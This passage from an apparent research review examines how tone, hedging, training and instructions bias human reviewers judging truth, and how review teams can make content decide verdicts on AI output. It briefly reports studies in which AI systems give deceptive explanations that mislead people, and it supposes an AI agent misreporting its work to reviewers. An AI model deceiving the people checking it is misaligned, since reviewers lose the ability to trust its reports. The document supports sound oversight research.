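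The evidence on fluency is much weaker than the evidence on confidence or length. *Eroding the Truth-Default* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) bases its claim of a "fluency trap" on the finding that people were more likely to think a human had written GPT-4's news fragments than those of six other models. But the study neither varied nor measured fluency, and the finding is about who people thought wrote the fragments, not whether they thought the fragments were true.

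Reviewers may rely more on polish when the material is difficult. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) had people evaluate answers from several models in three rounds. As the tasks became denser, the evaluators relied more on fluent language, clear structure and plausible citations, and accepted some well-written but wrong answers. The researchers changed the evaluation forms along with the tasks, and the evaluators may have become tired, so the study can't show that density was the cause. An experiment on density would need to vary the number of claims in an answer while keeping its style and the share of false claims the same.

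The evaluators also confused correctness with other qualities, such as relevance and consistency. Hosking and colleagues found a similar problem when they showed crowdworkers answers that a model had written for a different request. The crowdworkers rated these answers as less factual, even though their instructions were to judge factual accuracy regardless of the request. So besides overlooking real errors when the tone is assertive, reviewers can apparently see factual errors that aren't there when their overall impression is poor.

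### Misplaced trust and misplaced doubt

Confident wording, long explanations and warmth mostly cause misplaced trust, while hedges and warnings mostly cause misplaced doubt. The official-sounding health chatbot and the marks on individual tokens are exceptions. The number of mistakes of each kind depends on how often the AI is wrong.

Suppose reviewers judge 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong, and respond to hedged and unhedged answers as the participants in the medical experiment did.

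| Style of all 1,000 answers | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-person group, unhedged | 56 | 70 | 126 |
| First-person group, hedged | 48 | 97 | 145 |
| Impersonal group, unhedged | 67 | 47 | 114 |
| Impersonal group, hedged | 52 | 152 | 204 |

Adding impersonal hedges to every answer would prevent 15 cases in which reviewers trust a false answer, but cause 105 in which they doubt a true one. A team that counted only the falsehoods its reviewers missed would see an improvement, even though the total number of mistakes had nearly doubled.

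At the rates in the experiment, first-person hedges reduce the total number of mistakes when more than about 26% of the hedged answers are wrong, and impersonal hedges do so when more than about 43% are wrong. The open-weight models that Sadi and colleagues tested were wrong more often than that when they hedged, so hedges like theirs would probably prevent more mistakes than they caused. Hedges from a model that hedges routinely but is usually right would have the opposite effect.

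## When looking for deception makes reviewers doubt true messages

Reviewers often doubt a hedged answer unprompted. A review team can add to that doubt by telling them to watch for deception and giving them a list of warning signs, such as evasive phrasing or an emotional tone. One objection to such lists is that the signs are also common in true messages, so reviewers who look for them will flag true and false messages alike.

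Telling reviewers to look for deception could make them more suspicious whichever cues they use, so the instruction may matter more than the surface cues cited in that objection.

### Why warning signs add false alarms

Warning signs often appear in true messages. Courses on spotting misinformation commonly teach people to distrust emotional language. *An Inductive Learning Intervention to Improve News Veracity Discernment* (Modirrousta-Galian, Seabrooke and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 141,208 headlines about COVID-19 from reputable outlets such as the BBC and Reuters. In that analysis, 52% of headlines evoked negative feelings, 30% evoked positive ones and only 18% were neutral. A reader who distrusted every emotional headline would have doubted about four-fifths of them. False news tends to be more negative than true news, so the cue has some value, but far less than the advice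 implies.

Hedges are also an unreliable sign of deception. The truthful agent in RogueAI hedged 16.6% of its answers. Among people, uncertain wording may even be a weak sign of honesty. Hauch (2015), in *Meta-analyses on the detection of deception with linguistic and verbal content cues*, pooled 44 studies in which computer programs counted words, and found that truth-tellers used slightly more terms of uncertainty than liars. But speakers who seem uncertain are slightly more likely to be lying, so a reviewer told to watch for "uncertainty" could look for either uncertain wording or an impression of uncertainty, which point in opposite directions.

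A rule that tells reviewers to flag any message containing a certain sign can only add flags. Suppose a reviewer starts with the average rates from lie-detection experiments, flagging 47% of false messages and 39% of true ones, and then also flags every other message in which the sign appears. If the sign has nothing to do with what the reviewer was already reacting to, the new rates are:

H′ = H + (1 − H) × (share of false messages with the sign)

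F′ = F + (1 − F) × (share of true messages with the sign)

The table applies these formulas to a useless sign and to hedges, using the hedging rates of the two agents in RogueAI. The last row reverses the rule, so the reviewer passes any message with a supposed sign of truth.

| Added rule | False messages flagged | True messages flagged | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 39% | 0.20 | +0.18 |
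| Flag a useless sign found in 30% of all messages | 63% | 57% | 0.15 | −0.26 |
| Flag hedges | 63% | 49% | 0.35 | −0.15 |
| Pass a useless sign found in 30% of all messages | 33% | 27% | 0.16 | +0.52 |

The hedge rule improves sensitivity because hedges were diagnostic in that game, but it also shifts the reviewer from a mild lean towards belief to a mild lean towards suspicion. A content cue used in the same one-sided way would have the same effect. The useless sign of truth makes the reviewer much more trusting, although it is as uninformative as the useless sign of deception. In this model, the direction of the bias depends on whether the rule adds flags or removes them.

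Real reviewers may not behave like this. They might use the new sign instead of their first impressions, or fail to notice it.

### Whether people find the cues they look for

People can learn to recognise a cue without getting better at recognising lies. Stanley and Webster (2019), in *A comparison of the effectiveness of two types of deceit detection training*, randomly assigned 148 adults aged 60 or over to three groups. One group learned to recognise brief facial expressions, another learned verbal cues such as fewer details and less logical arguments, and the third had no training. All three judged videos of people lying or telling the truth about their opinions on subjects such as abortion and labour unions. Both trained groups got better at recognising their cues, but neither got better at detecting lies. The group trained on faces became less accurate, while the untrained group improved,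 apparently through practice alone.

Subtler cues can be hard to find even after training. Participants in *Veracity Judgments Based on Complications* (2024) had to look for "complications", a content cue that is more common in true accounts. A complication is something that happens and makes a situation harder than it needed to be, such as dropping one's lunch and having to queue for another.

The 38 people who had this training found 67% of the complications in a practice test. When they then judged transcripts, they looked for complications but did not identify them accurately, and their verdicts were no better than those of 49 untrained people.

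Vague cues are much easier to find, and if investigators count both emotion and the lack of it as signs of deception, they will always find a sign. *A critical appraisal of modern police interrogations* (Kassin, 2006) describes a US military case in which an investigator suspected a man because he had tried to stay calm but seemed nervous. Detectives in Florida suspected another man because his face flushed, not knowing that he had a social anxiety disorder. In California, detectives suspected a 14-year-old boy partly because he showed too little emotion after his sister's murder. The military jury acquitted the first man, and prosecutors dropped the charges against the other two.

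### How training changes verdicts

Training can make people more suspicious or more trusting, depending on what it tells them to look for. In *Training to detect what?* (2008), Masip, Alonso and colleagues ran two experiments in which people judged statements before and after a session that supposedly taught them to detect either deception or truthfulness. Afterwards, the deception group called more statements deceptive and the truthfulness group called fewer deceptive, while the judgements of an untrained control group did not change. Both trained groups also became more confident.

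Masip and colleagues explain this as a biased search, in which people who look only for signs of deception neglect signs of honesty. They suggest that teaching signs of truth could counteract professionals' suspicion, but they warn that good training is hard to design because the cues are weak. Their experiments are strong evidence that training doesn't always make people more suspicious, but the experiments don't compare surface cues with content cues.

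Across the wider literature, training seems to improve accuracy somewhat. Hauch, Sporer and colleagues (2016), in *Does Training Improve the Detection of Deception?*, pooled 30 studies that compared trained people with a control group. Training raised overall accuracy by 0.331 standard deviations. In the 11 studies that reported lies and truths separately, the gain was 0.422 for lies and only 0.060 for truths. When training taught cues to truth, only accuracy on truths improved.

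A larger improvement on lies than on truths does not prove a suspicion bias, because people who had only become more suspicious would have got worse at recognising truths. Suppose training raises the share of lies caught from 47% to 57% while people still recognise 61% of truths. Their sensitivity (d′) rises from 0.20 to 0.46, and their response bias (c) falls from +0.18 to +0.05, so they have lost most of their truth bias without becoming suspicious overall. If their sensitivity had stayed the same, catching 57% of lies would have meant flagging 49% of truths as lies instead of 39%.

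The average therefore suggests that sensitivity improved and that people also became more ready to say "lie". Some programmes could still have reduced accuracy on truths, because increases in others may have offset those reductions in the average.

Training in verbal content cues produced larger gains than training in nonverbal cues, vocal cues or a mixture, and feedback alone had only a small effect. This supports teaching content cues to improve sensitivity, but it provides little evidence about tone, length or formatting in written text. The pooled studies also differed in training length and method, so the kind of cue may not explain the whole difference.

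### What investigators are biased towards

Police training provides some of the clearest evidence of a shift towards suspicion. The Reid Technique, a widely taught interrogation method, treats long pauses, qualified answers, slouching and averted gaze as signs of deception. Its proponents say that trained investigators can judge truth and deception with 85% accuracy. Kassin describes a 1999 experiment in which he and a colleague gave randomly chosen students a short course in the method. These students and an untrained group then watched guilty and innocent people deny a mock crime. The trained students were less accurate than the untrained ones but more confident, and the training made them more inclined to see guilt.

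Meissner and Kassin (2002), in *He's Guilty!*, showed similar videos to 44 police investigators from Florida and Ontario, 20 trained students and 20 untrained students. Each person watched eight suspects, four of them guilty, and was told that between a quarter and three-quarters were lying. Training and experience made people more likely to answer "deceptive", but neither had a detectable effect on how well they told lies from truths. The comparison with investigators is weaker evidence than the 1999 experiment, because investigators differ from students in many ways besides training.

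In these experiments a suspect who lied was also guilty, so the results can't show whether investigators were quick to see lies or quick to see guilt. *I'd Know a False Confession if I Saw One* (Kassin, Meissner and Norwick, 2005) separated the two by using confessions. The researchers recorded prison inmates confessing to their own crimes and to crimes they had not committed, and chose ten confessions, half of them false. If investigators tended to see lies in general, they should have doubted the confessions more than other people did.

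The 57 investigators believed 67.1% of the false confessions, compared with 46.1% for the 61 students, while both groups believed about 63% of the true ones. Investigators with special training were also more likely to believe false confessions (a correlation of 0.27). Kassin and colleagues conclude that investigators presume guilt, which makes them doubt denials and believe confessions.

A reviewer who expects an AI agent to misbehave might make the same mistake. They could doubt its report that it completed a task properly, yet accept without checking its statement that it broke a rule. A test set containing only reassuring messages would capture only the first kind of error and make the reviewer seem suspicious of all messages.

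Half the participants watched the confessions on video and half only heard them. In a second experiment, 20 more investigators and 21 more students watched the videos after being told that exactly half the confessions were false. In the table, a flag is a confession that a participant doubted, and d′ and c are calculated from the group averages.

| Group | False confessions doubted | True confessions doubted | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion (c) |
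|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigators, video | 26.4% | 42.1% | −0.43 | +0.42 |
| Investigators, audio | 39.3% | 30.3% | 0.24 | +0.39 |
| Investigators, video, told half were false | 47.0% | 50.0% | −0.08 | +0.04 |
| Students, video | 49.7% | 44.1% | 0.14 | +0.08 |
| Students, audio | 58.1% | 30.0% | 0.73 | +0.16 |
| Students, video, told half were false | 54.3% | 46.7% | 0.19 | −0.01 |

Telling investigators how many confessions were false removed almost all of their bias, but they still did no better than chance. They also remained more confident than the students (7.03 out of 10, compared with 5.74). Both groups told true from false confessions better when they heard them without the picture, but how readily they judged a confession true barely changed.

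The study used only ten confessions, so a few unusually convincing or unconvincing inmates could account for much of the difference between video and audio. The results still suggest that expectations set the criterion and the available cues limit sensitivity.

### Whether the cue or the instruction is to blame

People can be suspicious even without surface cues. Masip and Herrero used short stories that gave readers no voice or manner to judge, yet police officers doubted the characters in crime stories more often than students did. The difference was clearest among novice officers, who answered "lying" 40% of the time, compared with 36% for experienced officers and 32% for students. About half of the novices had less than a year on the job, so years of meeting liars can't be the whole explanation. Recruits may already be more suspicious when they join, or may learn early that suspicion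 is part of the job.

Reviewers can also doubt answers without being told to look for deception. The crowdworkers who reported more errors in tentative answers had only been asked to mark errors. They reported fewer errors when the wording was confident, so attending to surface cues produces doubt or trust depending on the cue.

Knowing that the aim is to catch liars also seems harmless in some tasks. For example, it made little difference to the detail ratings that Verschuere and colleagues collected. A detail rating can count for a message as well as against it, unlike a list of warning signs.

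None of these studies separated the kind of cue from the direction of the search. Doing so would take an experiment with four groups, each looking for one of surface signs of deception, surface signs of truth, content signs of deception or content signs of truth. Masip and colleagues varied the direction of the search, while Hauch and colleagues compared kinds of cue across different studies. Together, their results suggest that a one-sided search, rather than the kind of cue, is the more likely cause of suspicion bias. Surface cues make the bias more harmful because they usually add too little sensitivity to make up for the extra false alarms.

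### Whether misinformation training creates general doubt

Misinformation researchers have been debating the same problem. Much of the debate is about *Bad News*, a browser game that more than a million people have played. Players spread misinformation themselves and learn six techniques, including emotional language, impersonation and conspiracy theories. The game's designers compare it to a vaccine because a weakened dose of misinformation is supposed to help people resist it later.

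Early evaluations found that players rated false headlines as less reliable after the game. This could mean that they had become better at recognising false headlines or that they now doubted all headlines. Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, in *Re-Examining the Bad News Game*, summarise analyses that separate these explanations. The table shows some of the results as changes, measured in standard deviations. A positive number in the last column means more doubt about all headlines, and an asterisk marks a change that could be due to chance.

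| Experiment | People | Change in telling true from false | Change in general doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| First evaluation, 2019 | about 14,200 | 0.17 | 0.40 |
| 2020, players | 198 with the control group | 0.09* | 0.47 |
| 2020, control group | | 0.05* | 0.12* |
| 2021, players | 118 with the control group | 0.12* | 1.40 |
| 2021, control group | | −0.20* | 0.55 |
| Indian universities, 2023 | 1,002 | 0.45 | 0.15 |

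In most of these experiments, participants became more doubtful, with little or no improvement in discernment. The 2021 control group also became more doubtful, so some of the change may come from taking the test twice. In the first evaluation, people rated the true headlines as almost perfectly reliable before they played. Those ratings had little room to rise, which makes the apparent gain in discernment hard to interpret.

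The large gain in the Indian experiment may have occurred because the second set of headlines was easier. Everyone saw the same set before the game and the other set afterwards. Seabrooke and colleagues repeated the test with 150 Indian participants and swapped the order of the sets for half of them. Neither discernment nor general doubt changed reliably. Each set had six false headlines and only two true ones, which is very few for measuring how people treat true news.

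Higham and his colleagues point out in separate work that even comparing average ratings of true and false headlines does not solve the problem. A very trusting reader with a d′ of 1 might accept 98% of true headlines and 84% of false ones, a gap of 14 percentage points. If the same reader moved to a neutral threshold, they would accept 69% of true headlines and 31% of false ones. The gap would grow to 38 points, although the reader would be no better at telling the headlines apart.

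Other measures against misinformation can also reduce belief in true information. Hoes and colleagues (2024), in *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, tested fact-checks, media-literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation on 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. All three reduced belief in false claims, but also in true ones.

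Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025) give the most substantial reply to the critics in *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*. They re-analysed 33 experiments on videos as well as games, with 37,025 participants. Both kinds of training improved people's ability to tell reliable from unreliable news, without making them more sceptical or more credulous overall. Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, calls this a direct rebuttal of the earlier re-analysis, which covered eight studies.

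The larger analysis makes it hard to argue that such training only increases doubt. Particular programmes still might, because an average over games and videos can hide differences between them. In a large sample, even a tiny improvement can be statistically significant. In one Swedish classroom study of *Bad News*, the gain in discernment was significant but only 0.06 standard deviations.

Seabrooke and colleagues suggest that *Bad News* disappoints because it teaches little about how to recognise true news, and because some of the techniques it covers also appear in reputable newspapers. They also doubt that explicit rules suit the task. Modirrousta-Galian and colleagues cite a study in which 327 Americans told true headlines from false ones at well above chance, but reported using a describable rule only 6% of the time.

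People can practise on labelled examples instead of being given a list of warning signs. In three experiments with 1,135 participants, Modirrousta-Galian and colleagues had people study true and false headlines and then classify more of them, with immediate feedback. The first experiment provided weak evidence that discernment improved. In the second, the researchers added badges for good performance, and the effect shrank, perhaps because the headlines became harder and participants saw themselves getting worse. In the third, they put the hardest headlines first and found strong evidence of improvement.

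Feedback may also reduce the doubt that a game creates. In *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions*, Leder, Schellinger and colleagues added exercises with feedback to the game *Bad News*. In one experiment with 2,558 people, general doubt rose by 0.35 standard deviations after the game alone and by 0.16 after the game with feedback. Discernment improved by only 0.06 with feedback, so the exercises limited doubt more than they improved discernment.

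These results look better than the small effect of feedback in lie-detection training. News may be easier to judge because readers can compare a headline with what they already know, whereas they know little that would help them check a stranger's account of an afternoon. Reviewers of AI output could be in either position, depending on how well they know the topic.

### Suspecting that a machine wrote the message

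Some reviewers may doubt a message because it sounds machine-written, but people are poor at judging authorship. In six experiments reported in *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman, 2023), 4,600 people could not reliably tell whether a person or a language model had written a self-description for a professional, dating or hospitality profile. They took first-person pronouns, contractions and mentions of family as signs of a human author, and the researchers could use those beliefs to produce machine-written profiles that seemed more human than profiles written by people.

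None of those features shows whether a profile is true. A reviewer who treated machine-sounding text as dishonest would doubt an accurate profile because it was formal and believe an invented one because it was chatty. The models in these experiments are old, and the words people associate with machines have probably changed since.

People seldom suspect AI in everyday messages unless somebody mentions it. In *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, Zhu and Molnar varied what readers knew about how a message had been written. Readers thought worse of the sender when they learned that AI had written the message. When nobody mentioned AI, they judged the sender about as favourably as if the sender had written it without AI. Their impressions remained too favourable even when the researchers said the sender might have used AI.

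The experiment measured opinions of the sender, so it doesn't show that disclosure makes people doubt a message's claims. It does suggest that the wording of AI text alone doesn't make people suspicious. Reviewers of AI output already know that an AI wrote it, and if that knowledge lowers their trust, it could do so equally for true and false messages.

### AI judges with a suspicion bias

Language models used as judges can be far more likely than people to judge that someone is lying. In *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments*, Markowitz and Levine (2025) had Gemini 1.5 Flash, a model now long out of date, judge whether people were lying. In interviews with people suspected of cheating, it correctly identified 85.8% of the lies but only 19.5% of the truths.

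Those rates give a d′ of about 0.21, almost the same as the 0.20 from people's average rates, and a c of about −0.97. The judge was therefore about as poor at telling lies from truths as people usually are, but strongly biased towards answering "lie". It would seem excellent if tested only on lies. If 100 of 1,000 statements were lies, it would flag about 86 of them along with about 725 true statements, so fewer than 11% of its flags would be right, compared with 10% if it flagged statements at random.

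The same model was biased towards judging statements true when people were describing their feelings about friends. Its bias therefore depended on the setting, much as police officers' bias did, so a criterion measured on one kind of message may not hold for another.

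## Setting up a review so that content decides the verdict

How readily a reviewer flags a message depends partly on the message's tone, the instructions and the setting. A review team chooses most of what reviewers see and the order in which they answer questions, so it can limit the influence of tone. It can also measure the remaining influence by mixing in messages it already knows to be true or false.

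### Defining the error

The team should first write down what counts as an error, because even researchers disagree. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) compares how papers define "hallucination", the usual word for a model's false statements. In 36 papers it means any factual error, and in 32 it means only an error the model states confidently.

Under the confident-error definition, a false claim doesn't count if it is hedged, so tone affects the verdict before anyone checks a fact. A team that wants content to decide the verdict should count every false claim, hedged or not.

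Reviewers also know where to look when they have a written list of error types. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), experts judged a model's answers to scholarly questions. The answers cited page 13 of a ten-page article and table 19 of an article with four tables. Without a list, the experts rarely noticed invented citation details, and one did so only because the model had got that expert's name wrong. With a list, five experts found such details. They used the list after a round without it, so practice may explain part of the improvement.

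Such a list could also make reviewers flag true messages, as lists of warning signs do. This is less likely if each entry describes a fault that a reviewer can confirm, such as a missing page, rather than an impression, such as evasiveness.

If two reviewers read the same source passage and still disagree about whether a claim is an error, the definition of an error needs more work. They need the same passage because facts take effort to check, and reviewers may disagree only because one of them looked harder. In the experiment by Hosking and colleagues, agreement between crowdworkers was 0.94 for refusals to answer, which are obvious, and 0.64 for factual errors, where 1 is perfect agreement.

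### Splitting the answer into claims

One wrong detail is easy to miss among several right ones. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked people to judge the claim that Joe Torre managed the New York Yankees to four World Series championships and ranks third among baseball managers with 2,326 wins. Only the rank was wrong; Torre was fifth. When asked to defend the claim, ChatGPT repeated the false rank, and some participants believed it. A reviewer given the rank as a separate claim would have had only one fact to look up.

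A language model can split text into separate claims. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) told GPT-4 to do this with short explanations and to replace pronouns so that each claim made sense alone. For example, "the network has even hired Trump's former campaign manager" became a claim that named Newsmax. They used the claims for analysis and did not test whether splitting helps reviewers.

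Splitting also settles where an error begins and ends. *SHAM-Bench* (2026) compares passages that people marked as errors with those an automatic detector marked. When the two overlapped, the detector's passage was sometimes longer than the human one, by 23 words on average, and sometimes shorter, by 31 words on average. Reviewers who highlight text freely could differ in the same way, making it hard to tell whether they had found the same error.

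Some errors appear only when claims are compared with each other. One model answer stated that more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, then gave the populations as about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Both figures could pass a check, but they put Brazil's share at about half. The list should therefore include the answer's main conclusion, and the reviewer should check whether the other claims support it. To test whether the list matches the answer, a colleague can read only the list and say what the answer claimed. If they get it wrong, something was lost or added when the answer was split into claims.

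### Checking each claim against a source

Si and colleagues compared several ways of helping people check claims. Eighty crowdworkers, 16 in each of five groups, judged 20 claims each, half of them true. Other people had written the claims to be hard to judge. Some groups saw ten passages retrieved from Wikipedia, a ChatGPT explanation based on those passages, or both. Another group saw ChatGPT's arguments for and against the claim.

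People without help were right 59% of the time, compared with 73% for those who read the passages and 74% for those who read the explanation. Those who read the explanation took 1.0 minute per claim, against 2.5 for those who read the passages. But ChatGPT gave the wrong verdict on 22% of the claims, and the averages don't show how people did on those claims separately.

| Help | Accuracy where ChatGPT's explanation was right | Accuracy where it was wrong |
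|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Arguments for and against | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |

Participants' verdicts were eight points more accurate with the explanation than with passages when ChatGPT was right, but 19 points less accurate when it was wrong. At those rates, explanations produce more correct verdicts overall if the model is right more than about 70% of the time. Current models are much more accurate than the GPT-3.5 version in this experiment, so explanations might now be better on average. But a review is meant to find the model's wrong answers, and an explanation from a similar model may contain the same mistakes. Passages are therefore safer for review, although the size of their advantage is uncertain with groups of 16.

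In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind found that an AI assistant made people more accurate at checking facts, but that people relied on it too much when it displayed explanations, confidence or verdicts. Showing only search results and evidence led to more appropriate trust.

Sources help only if they contain the answer. The passages contained all the evidence needed for 81.5% of the claims, and people were less accurate on the rest. One participant found only a couple of Bee Gees tours in the passages but still accepted the false claim that the band had toured eleven times. The review form should therefore allow "not enough evidence" and ask reviewers to copy the sentence that settled each claim. Reviewers who mark claims true or false without copying a sentence that addresses them have stopped checking.

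### Asking for a narrow rating before the verdict

A general impression of quality is a poor guide to truth. In the ratings Hosking and colleagues collected, refusing to answer lowered overall quality scores most, while factual errors lowered them much less.

Asking reviewers to mark errors before they give a verdict also makes the verdict depend more on those errors. Crowdworkers who did this gave quality ratings that followed the errors more closely than the ratings of people who rated quality alone. Overall scores from two teams are therefore not comparable if only one team used an error list.

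When a claim has a source, reviewers can judge only whether the source supports the claim, contradicts it or does neither. They can then reach the verdict by a fixed rule, such as calling an answer false if a source contradicts any of its claims. When a person describes an event that nobody can check, reviewers can rate how detailed the account is and use a set threshold to decide the verdict.

Asking reviewers to rate more criteria can make matters worse. In the study by Oliveira and colleagues, evaluators scored answers on many criteria and kept confusing one criterion with another, even after the researchers removed the criteria's names and left only plain questions. A team can test for this by including a few accurate but off-topic answers. If reviewers mark those as factually wrong, they are using the accuracy rating to judge overall quality.

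### Removing style or showing it separately

A neutral paraphrase can remove the tone from a claim before reviewers see it. "I'm absolutely certain the bridge opened in 1932" and "I'm not sure, but I think the bridge opened in 1932" both become "The bridge opened in 1932." The experiments on confidence and hedging suggest this should help, but they did not test paraphrases.

The main risk is that the paraphrase changes the claim. "The drug probably works" expresses doubt, while "The drug works in most patients" describes how often it works. A careless rewrite could reduce both to "The drug works." Asking a model for a whole new answer in a different tone is even riskier. When Hosking and colleagues did that, the real error rate changed along with the tone. A model's paraphrase may also make a false account look more truthful, as happened when a classifier judged plain paraphrases by Llama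 3.3.

Someone should therefore check a sample of paraphrases against the originals for changed numbers, names and qualifications. If even a few paraphrases change the meaning, reviewers are judging claims the model never made.

Reviewers judging whether a message is deceptive may also need the original wording, because evasiveness can be informative. The team can have them judge the paraphrase first, then show them the original and let them revise their verdicts. The revisions measure the effect of style. If many verdicts change and reviewers can't point to anything new in the content, tone is still influencing them.

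### Choosing reviewers

Expertise matters most when a source is hard to interpret. A lay reviewer can confirm a date in an encyclopedia, but may not be able to tell whether a clinical trial supports a claim about a drug. Expertise offers less protection against a convincing style. All the evaluators in the study by Oliveira and colleagues were academic researchers. None of them reported a problem when Gemini correctly said that a UNESCO charter didn't exist but then listed changes related to it.

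Reviewers' confidence in their own knowledge is a poor basis for choosing them. In the experiment by Danry and colleagues, people who said they knew more about a headline's subject believed false headlines slightly more after reading a deceptive explanation. The researchers did not test participants' knowledge, so the result doesn't show how expertise affects belief.

Careful checking may matter more than credentials for ordinary facts. Hosking and colleagues caught far more factual errors than their crowdworkers did in answers about everyday subjects such as recipes and products. A team can test candidate reviewers on messages in the relevant subject that it already knows to be true or false. If specialists do no better than lay reviewers on this test, the team would do better to spend the money on more checking time.

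### Setting time and pay

At 2.5 minutes per claim, a 500-word biography with 60 claims would take two and a half hours to check, so most teams will have to choose which claims people check. Jain and colleagues found that combining AI and human ratings according to the AI's confidence worked better than using either alone, so a team could send people the claims that an AI checker rates with low confidence.

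Checking only the claims with high uncertainty estimates can miss errors the AI makes confidently. *SpanUQ* (2026) points out that uncertainty estimates based on repeated answers are lowest when the model makes the same false claim every time. Reviewers should therefore also check a random sample of the claims with low estimates.

A flat fee pays reviewers more per hour if they skip sources. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, paid every participant $3.75. People spent 2.1 minutes on a question when they opened a source and 1.1 minutes when they didn't, so opening sources roughly halved their hourly earnings. Hosking and colleagues paid £0.60 for checking a pair of answers for errors, twice the fee for rating their quality. Neither experiment varied the pay for the same task, so they don't show how much pay matters, but a fee per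 item should at least cover the time needed to open every source.

The time a reviewer spends is a weak sign of good work. Si and colleagues found almost no overall correlation between time and accuracy (0.10). Among people who read ChatGPT's explanations, slower reviewers tended to be less accurate (−0.54), though that group had only 16 members. A fall in the share of sources that reviewers open during a shift is a better warning sign.

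### Seeding the review with messages of known truth

Mixing messages already known to be true or false into the ordinary work shows whether the procedure succeeds. These messages should cover every combination of truth and style, because if the confident ones are mostly true and the hedged ones mostly false, a reviewer who judges only by tone will still get most of them right.

A team could start with 200 facts and alter half of them to make them false. It would write a confident and a hedged version of each claim, changing only the words that express certainty, and label both versions true or false based on the claim without the hedge. Each reviewer would see one version of each claim, with 50 claims in each of four groups: true and confident, true and hedged, false and confident, and false and hedged. Half the reviewers would see the opposite versions, so that differences in subject matter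 could not explain a difference between styles.

The labels need checking as well. In *SHAM-Bench*, a detector missed 2,524 of the 10,066 errors that people had marked. GPT-5.4 classified 64% of those misses as human labelling mistakes, which would be about 16% of all the marked errors. Danry and colleagues print an example that labels "The black box in a plane is black" as true and treats the explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive. Flight recorders are bright orange, so a reviewer who correctly judged the statement false would be marked wrong.

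Suppose one reviewer gives these results:

| Style | False items flagged | True items flagged | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion (c) | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 20 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 1.03 | +0.77 | 65% |
| Hedged | 35 of 50 | 20 of 50 | 0.78 | −0.14 | 65% |

The z-values behind these scores are −0.25 and −1.28 for confident answers, and +0.52 and −0.25 for hedged ones.

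Style mainly moved the reviewer's criterion, from trusting to slightly suspicious. Accuracy alone would not show this, because the reviewer is right equally often in both styles. The change of 0.91 in c is well beyond its margin of error of about 0.4, but the difference of 0.25 in d′ has a margin of about 0.8 and could easily be due to chance. One reviewer would need to judge roughly ten times as many items to establish a difference in sensitivity that small.

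The example also shows why the design needs all four combinations. If the team had used only confident truths and hedged falsehoods, the same reviewer would have flagged 10% of the truths and 70% of the falsehoods, for a high d′ of 1.81. With only hedged truths and confident falsehoods, the reviewer would have flagged 40% of each, for a d′ of 0.

If the criterion shifts with tone, neutral paraphrases or a fixed rule about what evidence justifies a flag would be better remedies than more practice at recognising errors, which would not fix the shift. The team can then repeat the test to see whether the two values of c are closer together.

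### Explanations, sources and visible contradictions

The same design can test an aid by showing it with half the true messages and half the false ones. Kim and colleagues did this with 308 people, who each answered eight factual questions with help from a fictional model that was wrong half the time. The researchers varied whether the model's answer came with an explanation and whether it came with three links to real, relevant sources. In this table, rejecting the model's answer counts as a flag, and d′ and c are calculated from the published rates.

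| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 | +0.61 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 | +0.86 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | +0.15 | +0.55 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | +0.10 | +0.79 |

Explanations mainly made people more trusting, while sources mainly helped them tell right answers from wrong ones, though they remained poor at it. Without sources, people were more likely to accept wrong answers than right ones (negative sensitivity), because the researchers had chosen questions that fewer than half of a pilot group answered correctly, so the wrong answers tended to seem more plausible. A team that seeds its review with such questions would make competent reviewers look worse than chance, so it's worth trying the items on a few people first.

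Contradictions within an explanation also helped people reject wrong answers. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, including the one about Brazil. People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with these explanations and 83.3% of those with consistent ones. The comparison includes only three questions with contradictory explanations. No explanation for a right answer contradicted itself, so the experiment can't show whether people would also reject a right answer because of a careless slip in its explanation. In the study by Si and colleagues, 40.7% of the correct judgements that went against a wrong explanation relied on the explanation contradicting itself.

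Wrong AI verdicts mislead people more when they come with deceptive explanations. Danry and colleagues had 1,192 people rate statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), then see an AI's verdict and revise their rating. Wrong verdicts without explanations raised belief in false news headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a deceptive explanation raised belief in the false headlines by another 0.32 points and lowered belief in the true ones by another 0.72.

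Deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. The two kinds did not differ reliably in length, sentiment, reading level or subjectivity, so those surface cues probably don't explain the result. Honest explanations may have had less effect because they often confirmed what people already thought. Explanations whose reasons didn't support their conclusions were less effective at making people believe false headlines, so it is worth having reviewers check whether the reasons support the conclusion.

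### Citations that reviewers count without opening

Sources help much less when people don't open them. In the 2025 experiment by Kim and colleagues, 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When people did open a source, they accepted 81.7% of right answers and 63.0% of wrong ones (d′ of about 0.57). When sources were available but people didn't open them, they accepted 74.8% of right answers and 75.8% of wrong ones (d′ of about zero). The people who opened sources may have been more careful anyway, so opening them may not account for the whole difference.

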